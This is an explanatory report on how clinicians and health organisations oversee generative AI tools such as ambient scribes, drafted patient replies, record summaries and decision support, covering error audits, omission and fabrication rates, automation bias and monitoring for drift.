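# Human oversight of generative AI in clinical work: checking its output and monitoring its performance

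## What does it mean for a clinician to oversee generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text or images, in response to a request. Tools that generate text have spread quickly in health care since late 2022. They draft visit notes, replies to patients' questions, summaries of long records, and advice about diagnoses. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to generate new text.

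An LLM can produce a wrong statement in fluent, professional prose, so the usual safeguard is clinician review, often called "human in the loop". A clinician reads an AI output and accepts, edits or rejects it before it takes effect. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this clinician the "final filter", but warns that people do not always review as effectively and consistently as this role requires. More broadly, the hospital or practice that deploys a tool can also oversee it by monitoring many of its outputs over time.

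### The four main uses

An ambient scribe captures the speech in a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It can also produce other documents from the same conversation, such as letters, an example given in NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*.

LLMs can draft replies to messages that patients send to a clinic through an online portal. The clinician then edits and sends the draft or writes a reply from scratch. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. The live pilots ran mostly inside the software of Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, and often used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Clinicians in those pilots used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before being sent.

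A record summary condenses a patient's chart, for example for a nurse taking over a shift or a team receiving a patient from another hospital. The chart may run to hundreds of pages that nobody on the current team has read. The clinician who is supposed to check the summary is often using it to avoid reading the chart.

In decision support, the output is advice, such as a list of possible diagnoses, treatment options or an answer about a drug. Clinicians get this advice from specialised medical products and from general chatbots. They may be able to check it against a guideline or a research paper, but sometimes there is nothing so definite.

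These uses overlap in practice. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, asked general practitioners (GPs) what they used their scribes for. Of the 216 current users who answered, 20 (9%) described help with clinical decisions, such as suggestions for a differential diagnosis, which goes beyond the tools' intended use. GPs may therefore be using a tool for decision support that their practice approved only for taking notes.

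### One visit note, from recording to signature

An invented visit shows where errors can enter and who can notice them. A 70-year-old woman sees her doctor about dizziness. She did not faint, and she stopped taking one of her blood-pressure tablets two weeks ago. The doctor measures her blood pressure while she is lying down and again while she is standing, finds a drop, and does not read the numbers aloud.

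1. The doctor opens the patient's record, tells her about the scribe and starts it. In England explicit consent is not necessary for this use in individual care, but transparency is essential, according to the NHS guidance covered in Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). If the wrong record is open, only the doctor is likely to see it. The patient can object to the recording.

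2. The software turns speech into a transcript. "Did not faint" can come out as "did faint", a confusion that Derksen and colleagues mention among clinicians' reports of inaccuracies. Nobody is watching at this point. The doctor can trace the mistake afterwards only if the tool keeps the transcript or the audio and makes it available.

3. The LLM turns the transcript into a structured note. It may add a normal heart examination that never took place. That is a fabrication: content in an output that its source does not support, often called a "hallucination". It may also leave out the stopped tablet, which is an omission: information in the source that mattered and is missing from the output. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* lists lost negatives and distorted timing among the other risks. The supplier can run automatic checks at this step, but no person sees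 the text yet.

4. The doctor reads the draft and edits it. She was in the room, and she alone knows the blood-pressure readings that never reached the microphone. She can read for plausibility, or she can do verification, which means checking an output against its source, such as the transcript or the record. The invented heart examination is perfectly plausible, so only her memory or the transcript will expose it. The missing tablet is harder still, because there is nothing on the screen to make her stop.

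5. She signs, and the draft becomes her own statement in the record. After that, errors come to light only if someone reads the note for another purpose: a pharmacist who sees the tablet still on the medication list, a colleague at the next visit, or the patient herself through the portal. If the recording no longer exists, none of them can verify the note against what the patient said.

6. Months later another tool summarises the record. The signed note is now a source. A summary that repeats its error is faithful to that source and passes verification.

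Reviewing the draft is the only form of oversight in which someone who knows the visit checks the text before it takes effect, so much depends on the reviewer's sensitivity, the share of faulty outputs they flag. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong, lowers that share. AHRQ notes that this bias is stronger under time pressure and heavy workload, the conditions that lead clinics to buy these tools. AHRQ also describes automation complacency, in which people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails and then miss the rare failure. In the survey behind *Ambient AI in primary care*, UK GPs described scribe errors as common but usually minor, and a reviewer who sees mostly minor errors has little reason to expect a serious one.

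### How these tools differ from a risk score

Hospitals used predictive AI before they had LLMs, and much of what they know about supervising AI comes from those earlier tools. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes* quotes the US government's health IT office, which defines predictive AI as statistics and machine learning that "classify or produce a risk score for individuals". A sepsis model, for instance, gives one number per patient. Some days later, an analyst can check which patients developed sepsis and count the model's hits, misses and false alarms.

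A visit note is open-ended text with dozens of separate statements, any of which can be right, wrong or missing. The faults also vary greatly in seriousness, from a misspelt street name to a wrong dose. Before calculating a single accuracy figure, someone has to decide what counts as a statement and how serious each fault is.

There is also no single correct answer. Two careful doctors would write different notes of the dizzy patient's visit, and both could be fine, so a program cannot compare the draft with an answer key. Waiting will not reveal the answer either, though it often does with sepsis. Someone has to judge the draft by checking it against the source.

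An LLM can produce different outputs from the same input. It builds text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the note. Suppliers can reduce this variation but often can't eliminate it. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* cites an older test in which Omiye and colleagues put clinical scenarios to four commercial LLMs and got inconsistent responses when they repeated the queries. Those models are out of date, but LLMs still generate text this way, so a tool that handled a test case well once may handle it badly the next time.

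The model behind a generative AI tool usually belongs to an outside supplier, which can change it. Suppliers can also change risk scores, but hospitals more often help build those. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 55% of hospitals with predictive AI had developed some of it themselves, compared with 29% of those with generative AI. Among the generative AI users, 85% had tools from third-party developers. A silent update happens when a supplier replaces the model or rewrites its instructions without telling the hospital. The drafts change, but the product's name and screen stay the same. Drift is any change over time in how well a deployed tool performs, and a silent update is one possible cause.

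### Review by the clinician, monitoring by the organisation

Because of these properties, reviewing each output is only part of oversight. The organisation also has to test the tool, starting with local validation, which means trying it on the organisation's own patients, records and workflow before relying on it. Staff can do part of this in silent mode, running the tool on live cases without showing its output to those giving care. Once the tool is in use, they can draw an audit sample, a random set of recent outputs that clinicians check against the source. They can also compare versions of the tool by running each on a reference set, a fixed collection of cases with judgments that clinicians have agreed on. An AI judge, a model that grades another AI system's output against written criteria, may let them check more outputs than people have time to read.

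A clinician knows things that no audit can recover, such as how the patient looked and what she did and didn't examine. She can also stop a bad draft before it has any effect. But she doesn't see everyone else's drafts. Suppose one draft in 200 has a serious fault, and an unannounced update doubles that rate. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would go from one faulty draft every ten working days to one every five. Even if she caught them all, she would have little reason to suspect more than bad luck. In a hospital with 500 such doctors, faulty drafts would rise from 50 a day to 100, and people checking outputs across the whole hospital would have a chance of noticing the increase.

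Monitoring can also find faults concentrated in particular hospitals or patient groups, if someone breaks the results down that way. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review mainly about AI for endoscopy images, notes that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or patient group. This is no less likely with systems that generate text. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of 17 empirical studies of generative tools in hospital workflows, concluded that tools with good average quality could still make consequential errors and need substantial verification.

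The organisation's checks also have limits. Most happen after the note has taken effect, so they help later patients more than the current one. An auditor with the transcript can find the fabricated heart examination if the doctor described her real examination aloud, but he cannot know about the blood-pressure drop that she never mentioned. Usage logs are also ambiguous, because a draft that a doctor signed without edits may have been flawless, or she may not have read it.

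Each kind of oversight also depends on the other. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* proposes that human control is meaningful only when the user has sufficient competence, time, information, authority and an effective alternative. The clinician brings the competence, but she depends mostly on the organisation and the supplier for time in her schedule, access to the transcript and the freedom to write the note herself. If she has ten seconds and no transcript, her signature is weak evidence that the note is accurate. The organisation in turn relies on her reports of the errors she corrects, which are its easiest source of information about the tool.

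### How widely clinicians use them

The best national figures for hospitals come from the United States. Richwine and colleagues analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025, and estimated that 77% used generative AI. A year earlier, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put the figure at 31.5%, but it counted only tools integrated with the electronic record. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, so use of integrated tools roughly doubled in a year.

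A hospital can count as a user when a single department has the tool, so hospital figures don't show how many clinicians use it. Two surveys from early 2026 cover individual doctors. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians and found that 72% used at least one AI tool. Its headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. In the UK, *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,004 GPs, in which 52% used generative AI in clinical practice, up from 20% in early 2024 and 25% in 2025. The table compares the three groups, with the UK figures recalculated as shares of all the GPs who responded.

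| Use | US hospitals, 2025 | US physicians, 2026 | UK GPs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 73% | 28% (includes charts and billing codes) | 21% (scribes) |
| Drafted replies to patients | 42% | 19% | no figure |
| Record summaries | 33% (nursing handover) | 28% | 6% |
| Decision support | 54% (includes predictive AI) | 17% (assistive diagnosis) | 14% (differential diagnosis) |

The categories do not match exactly, and the match is loosest in the decision-support row. Even so, the top row shows a wide gap, with nearly three-quarters of US hospitals having ambient documentation somewhere and little more than a quarter of physicians using AI for their notes. The hospital figure may also be a little high. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) used Epic's records of which health systems had installed or were installing a scribe from its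 marketplace. It found a rate of 62.6% among Epic hospitals in June 2025, although its method missed any scribe bought elsewhere.

Estimates of scribe use among UK GPs vary more. *Ambient AI in primary care* gives 14% for August 2025, while Derksen and colleagues found 40% a month or two later, with current users running the scribe in 60% of their consultations on average. Derksen's respondents were younger than the GP workforce, but age made little difference to whether they had ever used a scribe. The gap between the estimates probably comes from how the two surveys recruited respondents, since neither drew a random sample. A fair estimate for early 2026 is somewhere between a fifth and two-fifths.

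The evidence on decision support worldwide is more limited. *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* (Rai) reports a survey of 2,757 doctors and nurses by Elsevier, a publisher with a commercial interest in the subject. Of those who used AI for work, 56% used general tools such as ChatGPT frequently or always, and 34% used clinical-specific tools that often, up from 22% a year before.

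That last figure matters for oversight because an organisation can monitor a tool only if it knows its staff use it. Among the GPs in the survey by Blease and colleagues who used generative AI, 67% used ChatGPT. Clinicians often adopt scribes informally too. In the survey by Derksen and colleagues, 63% of current users had chosen their scribe on a colleague's recommendation, and only 26% mentioned that their practice had commissioned it. NHS England has issued national guidance on scribes, but for other AI tools, the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* found that implementation in general practice appears to depend heavily on the local policies of practices and regional care boards. If there is no such policy and a doctor has chosen the tool herself, her own reading of the draft may be the only oversight.

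## What do these tools get wrong, and how often?

Most of the evidence on errors concerns AI scribes, because researchers can compare a note with a recording of the visit. They find fabrications, omissions, distorted facts, such as a wrong dose, and correct facts under the wrong heading. Estimates of how many notes contain an error range from 6% to 97%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers counted errors.

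### An audit of three scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes. Of these, 57 were recordings of UK primary-care visits in which real clinicians saw actors playing patients, 45 were simulated US clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe generated two versions of each note, so the audit covered 565 notes.

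Claude Opus 5, an LLM from Anthropic, searched every note 12 times, 11 times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and discarded those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each checked every remaining candidate against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if they defensibly could. A third model decided when they disagreed. The 618 candidates that survived were in 177 notes, so 31.3% of notes had at least one verified error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). There were probably about 265 separate errors, because several searches often found the same one.

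"Verified" here means that a finding survived the models' review. Two clinicians then checked samples without knowing which candidates had survived. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also upheld all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in. The samples are too small to tell whether the models had rejected real errors or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

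The largest group of failures (111 findings) involved allergies and medication. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. In another note, ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. During a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

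Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone calls, in ten consultations altogether. In one of them, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet the note has an examination section that describes the rash. The scribe had presented the patient's description as the clinician's observation, which a later reader will probably trust more.

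Scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. They recorded an ECG that still needed booking as performed that day, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. In one consultation, two products recorded a thumb splint that the clinician had proposed and immediately withdrawn. Another common error, omitting the diagnosis, came from a single product. In one case, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the advice that followed without the diagnosis.

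Some failures partly reflect how the test was set up. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and they often made up a name or sex when the name was inaudible or the sex was not stated. One note describes a patient called John Smith as a 32-year-old woman, and another names the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The scribes also replaced "yesterday" with a calendar date calculated from the day of the test. Without invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a verified failure falls to 24.8%. Even that figure does not predict how often a scribe connected to the record would fail. Such a scribe would have fewer gaps to fill, but it might mishandle conflicts between the record and the conversation, which the audit could not test.

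The consultations were replayed or simulated, and real ones are longer and messier. The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of material, because failures appeared in 43.4% of notes on the UK recordings and 13.5% of notes on one set of the researchers' own scenarios. The three products had failures in 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes, but the first received transcripts and the other two received audio, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

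The paper is a preprint, and its authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Fox is chief executive of Composo, according to McKay in *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. Composo describes its software as a tool for evaluating LLM applications, so it gains if hospitals conclude that scribes make many errors and that measuring them is difficult. The researchers report that they used no Composo product in the measurements. They also released their prompts, findings and verdicts, but the scribes' terms of service prevented them from releasing the notes.

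### What happened when the reviewing instruction changed

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their count depended on the reviewer. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. The original, strict instruction told the model to reject a candidate if it was uncertain or if it could defend the note as a paraphrase, a justified inference or clinically immaterial. The lenient instruction told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even something minor.

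The model confirmed 9.3% of the candidate errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Between the two, 902 candidates changed from rejected to confirmed, and none changed the other way. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

Text under the wrong heading shows why the gap is so large. If a note mentions a penicillin allergy under social history, a reviewer about to sign it would want the allergy moved, but a reviewer looking for any defence of the note can point out that the allergy is there. In the sample, the strict panel confirmed 4.3% of these candidates, and the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%.

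The choice of model also mattered, though less. GPT-5.5 working alone under the strict instruction flagged 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5 did. None of these figures is the true rate, because there is no agreed standard to check them against. They also exclude any errors that the original searches missed.

Like Fox and colleagues, two research teams at scribe suppliers have found that the error rates measured for their own products depend on how errors are judged. Vachhani and colleagues (2026) reduced the share of notes flagged for fabrication from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported. In Bergman and colleagues (2026), an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians judging the same notes unaided found errors in 6.2%. A hospital comparing suppliers that report error rates of 6% and 24% could therefore be looking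 at equally good products.

How common errors appear also depends on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 LLM-written notes sentence by sentence. The notes were based on UK recordings from the collection that Fox and colleagues later used. They found fabrications in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and omissions affecting 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. A note had about 29 sentences and a transcript about 110, so these rates amount to about two fabricated sentences for every five notes and nearly four omitted sentences per note.

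Those averages also cover 18 versions of the system, some much worse than others. In one comparison on 25 consultations, a rewritten prompt cut major fabrications from four to one. Adding a step that first broke the transcript into separate facts raised them from four to 25. Asgari and colleagues give their address in the preprint as Tortus AI, a supplier of AI scribes, so this study also has a commercial interest behind it.

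### How common are omissions?

When people audit the notes, omissions are usually the most common error by far. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read scripts of real visits aloud to two commercial scribes, then looked for errors in the 44 notes. They found 127, and omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. For *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played eight acted consultations to seven scribes and compared each note with a human-checked transcript. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. Fox and colleagues cite two other audits, in which omissions made up 76.3% of errors by five scribes and 86.3% of errors in notes by ChatGPT-4, a model that is now out of date.

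Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe in live use at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used it for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of the assessed notes, fabrications in 11.5%, and irrelevant or misattributed parts of the conversation in 9.3%. An omission was anything the physician would have included in their own note, so the omission rate depended partly on how each physician writes. It also excluded any missing details that the physicians had forgotten.

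The table compares these audits with the two standards that Fox and colleagues used. The figures for Taylor and colleagues come from adding up their published counts.

| Audit | Who judged the errors | Notes with at least one error | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, strict | AI models | 31.3% | 23.1% |
| Fox and colleagues, lenient (sample) | AI model | 96.5% | 28.2% |
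| Biro and colleagues | Residents who had read the scripts aloud | 70% | 83% and 54% |
| Taylor and colleagues | The physician who saw the patient | 32% | 45% |
| Draper and colleagues | Researchers with a transcript | no figure | 83.8% |

The strict count by Fox and colleagues has the smallest share of omissions, partly because the models confirmed only 6.1% of the candidates from the omission search, compared with 24.6% of those from the fabrication search. A model can confirm a fabrication by finding nothing in the transcript to support it, but to confirm an omission it has to decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note. The researchers examined 40 rejected omissions and found that ten had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor might still count a drug missing from the medication list as an omission, even if the note mentions it elsewhere.

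Strictness cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of omissions was only 28.2% under the lenient instruction. The searches probably mattered too, since only one of the 11 targeted searches looked for omissions and the other ten were bound to add other kinds of error. The products also differ. The same reviewers found a 29-percentage-point gap between the two scribes that Biro and colleagues tested. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in counting alone could produce the disagreement between published audits. Their experiment supports this well for the number of errors but less well for the mix of errors, because changing the reviewer moved the share of omissions by at most 12 percentage points.

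The share of notes with at least one omission is easier to compare. Fox and colleagues found 15.4% in their strict count, and Taylor and colleagues found 18%. The products and methods differed, so the similarity may be partly luck.

### Frequency and potential harm

Draper and colleagues had four doctors rate each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Severe errors, those with an average score of 4 or more, made up 18.8% of fabrications, 17.6% of factual inaccuracies and 5.3% of omissions. Omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of all severe errors. Per 1,000 errors, there were about 44 severe omissions, 15 severe fabrications and 15 severe inaccuracies. A fabrication is therefore more likely to be severe than an omission, but a hospital that worked only on fabrications would leave most of the severe errors in place.

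The sentence-level study by Asgari and colleagues shows the same pattern. It classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. By that definition, 44% of the fabrications and 17% of the omissions were major, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major fabrications.

Taylor and colleagues give the most useful figure for live practice. Their physicians rated each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, and 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%) had an error in the top two of six categories. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. At that rate, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see about one such draft daily. The estimate comes from one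 product in 2024 and from volunteers who rated their own notes, so it may not hold for current scribes. Nine notes had serious fabrications and seven had serious omissions, but these counts are too small to contradict the other two studies.

In the audit by Fox and colleagues, an LLM graded 476 of 617 verified findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change clinical action or safety. The models had already removed most of the minor errors, so this proportion doesn't apply to scribe errors in general.

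A note can also be useful despite omissions. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) found omissions with all six scribes they tested but still rated every product's notes good or excellent.

All these grades are opinions about what an uncorrected error could do. They don't measure how many errors reviewers miss and leave in the signed note, or how many of those harm a patient. In the editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue that studies have shown that scribes probably save time, and that researchers should now measure harm systematically.

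### Are clinicians' own notes any better?

A scribe's error rate is more informative when compared with the rate for notes that clinicians write themselves. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate of at least one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their own system averaged about 0.4 fabricated and 3.8 omitted sentences per note, which looks similar or slightly better. But the human figures come from an earlier study that used its own definitions, and the reviewing experiment shows how much definitions can change a count. The earlier study also tested BART, an older language model, which made 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per note, so the technology has probably improved a great deal.

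Two direct comparisons favour the humans. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared a supplier's AI scribe with physicians on the same visits. Fox and colleagues report that reviewers found fabrications in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note, and a physician's note can include something true that was never said aloud, so some of the 20% may not be errors. All the authors had ties to the supplier, which makes a result against its own product more credible.

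The other comparison comes from the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former soldiers. Reddy and colleagues gave five simulated cases to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The AI notes scored lower than the human ones on every measure, and were especially weak on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness (UW Medicine, 2026). For a case of acute back pain, human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

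These scores measure the overall quality of a note rather than its errors. The scale is also unreliable. Fox and colleagues point out that when Walker and colleagues (2017) had two people use it to rate the same emergency department notes, the correlation between their scores was only 0.07. Averages over 30 raters are steadier than one person's score. People writing notes for a study may also take more care than a doctor at the end of a busy clinic.

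The human baseline also varies by setting. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that existing documentation in intensive care is error-prone too, with omissions particularly common. A fair test would count errors the same way in AI scribe notes and ordinary clinic notes from the same visits. The audit by Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison. On present evidence, scribe notes are probably somewhat worse than notes a person writes carefully, and nobody knows how they compare with notes written in a hurry.

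Even if the error rates were equal, the kinds of errors would differ. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a clinic that uses a scribe in Dutch, describes how the stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg", or plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol became a statement that the patient reported no fun. Any reader would notice those errors. But the clinic also once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after a patient had described their cancer history, and a doctor might have written that line.

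### Replies to patients and hospital summaries

Most of the evidence on drafted replies to patients is about how the drafts are used. The heavy editing in the pilots that Guo and colleagues reviewed does not give an error rate, because a nurse may rewrite a draft that misses a warning sign or one that is just too long or too formal, and both count as edits.

Evidence on hospital summaries is also limited, and some of it comes from older models. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-4 and its 2022 predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 100 emergency visits. The models could write accurate summaries, but they also fabricated information and left out relevant facts. On average, the errors had a low potential for harm. The models worked from the emergency clinician's own note, so the study could not detect what the clinician had failed to write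 down.

Counting errors is at least as much of a problem for summaries as for scribes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

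## Do clinicians catch the errors, and what does checking cost?

Doctors often miss errors, including dangerous ones, in AI drafts. For each faulty draft in a simulation with 20 physicians, at least 13 missed the error. Careful checking also takes time, and in several pilots of AI-drafted replies, clinicians saved little or no time overall.

### Four faulty drafts and 20 physicians

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Joshua Biro and colleagues, who also ran one of the scribe audits described earlier, tested how well doctors review drafted replies. They gave each of 20 primary care physicians, from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area, 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts. The physicians edited the drafts and "sent" them.

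Four of the drafts contained significant errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a medication's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can be fatal without urgent treatment.

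The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and the one involving ketoacidosis was missed by 15.

Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft without correcting it. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a clinician has checked the content, because a physician can shorten a reply or soften its tone without considering whether the diagnosis is right.

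Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. They had sent most of the faulty drafts, so their confidence is not evidence that the replies were safe.

The sample of 20 physicians was small, and four errors can't represent every error an LLM might make. Physicians may also take more care with real patients, whose histories they often know. All the physicians saw drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

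### How many faulty drafts still go out?

The share of replies that reach patients with a fault depends on how many drafts are faulty and how many of those reviewers catch. Suppose 5% of drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 30% of them, close to the rate in the simulation. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are faulty. Reviewers catch 15 and send the other 35, so 3.5% of all replies go out with a fault.

To cut the share of all drafts that are faulty and missed by reviewers to 1%, reviewers would have to catch 80% of the faulty drafts. If they still caught 30%, the supplier would instead have to cut the share of faulty drafts from 5% to about 1.4%.

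The 5% is an assumption, and the true rate depends on the tool, the messages and what counts as a fault. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If reviewers caught a third of those, nearly 5% of replies would still carry that risk.

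The calculation also treats the reviewers' sensitivity as fixed, but they may catch a smaller share of errors as the tool improves. If the supplier cuts the share of faulty drafts from 5% to 3% and reviewers still catch 30% of them, the share of replies that go out faulty falls from 3.5% to 2.1%. If reviewers see so few errors that they stop looking, it falls only to 3%, and most of the improvement is lost.

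### Experiments with wrong advice

Clinicians may be tempted to accept a drafted reply because the text is already finished. They have more room to think for themselves when using decision support, but experiments show that wrong advice from these tools affects doctors too.

The most relevant experiment is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult an LLM's suggestions whenever they wished. For one group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

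The newsletter AI-Rx reports mean diagnostic accuracy of 73.3% in that group and 84.9% in the group with error-free suggestions. These figures differ by 11.6 percentage points, but the newsletter gives the gap as 14, which may reflect a statistical adjustment. If accuracy fell only on the three altered cases, it fell by about 23 points on those cases.

AI-Rx concludes that automation bias is not an education problem, but the trial can't support that. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that every participant had the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Training didn't prevent the harm, but it may have reduced it. The trial also compared doctors given bad advice with doctors given correct advice, so part of the gap reflects the help the second group got. It can't show whether doctors did worse with bad advice than they would have with none.

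*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, describes a simulation that did compare 223 healthcare professionals with their own unaided performance. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The AI may not have been generative.

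In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases of rare blood disease before and after seeing an LLM's output. When the output was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900, so the size of the effect is unknown. The physicians also tended to rate the biased outputs as neutral or bad, so some apparently had doubts but still couldn't reach a better diagnosis.

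Clinicians also tend to follow bad advice when they think it comes from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Older evidence from mammography

The clearest measurements of automation bias come from imaging, which involves a different kind of AI and a different task. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

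| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably don't apply to ordinary screening, where AI systems are wrong much less often and a reading has consequences for a patient.

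The radiologists in this experiment had the mammogram on the screen beside the suggestion, and they still followed the suggestion. A doctor reviewing a visit note often has no transcript open and has to check the note against her fading memory of the visit.

Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study that is more relevant to omissions. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI failed to flag a cancer, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The lack of a prompt seems to have led readers to look less carefully, and a fluent note that leaves out a drug could have a similar effect. But the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

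### Why reviewers miss errors

Fluent writing is one likely reason clinicians miss errors in AI drafts. When a tired colleague writes a note, clumsy phrasing or a gap may prompt the reader to look again, but an AI draft has few such clues. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

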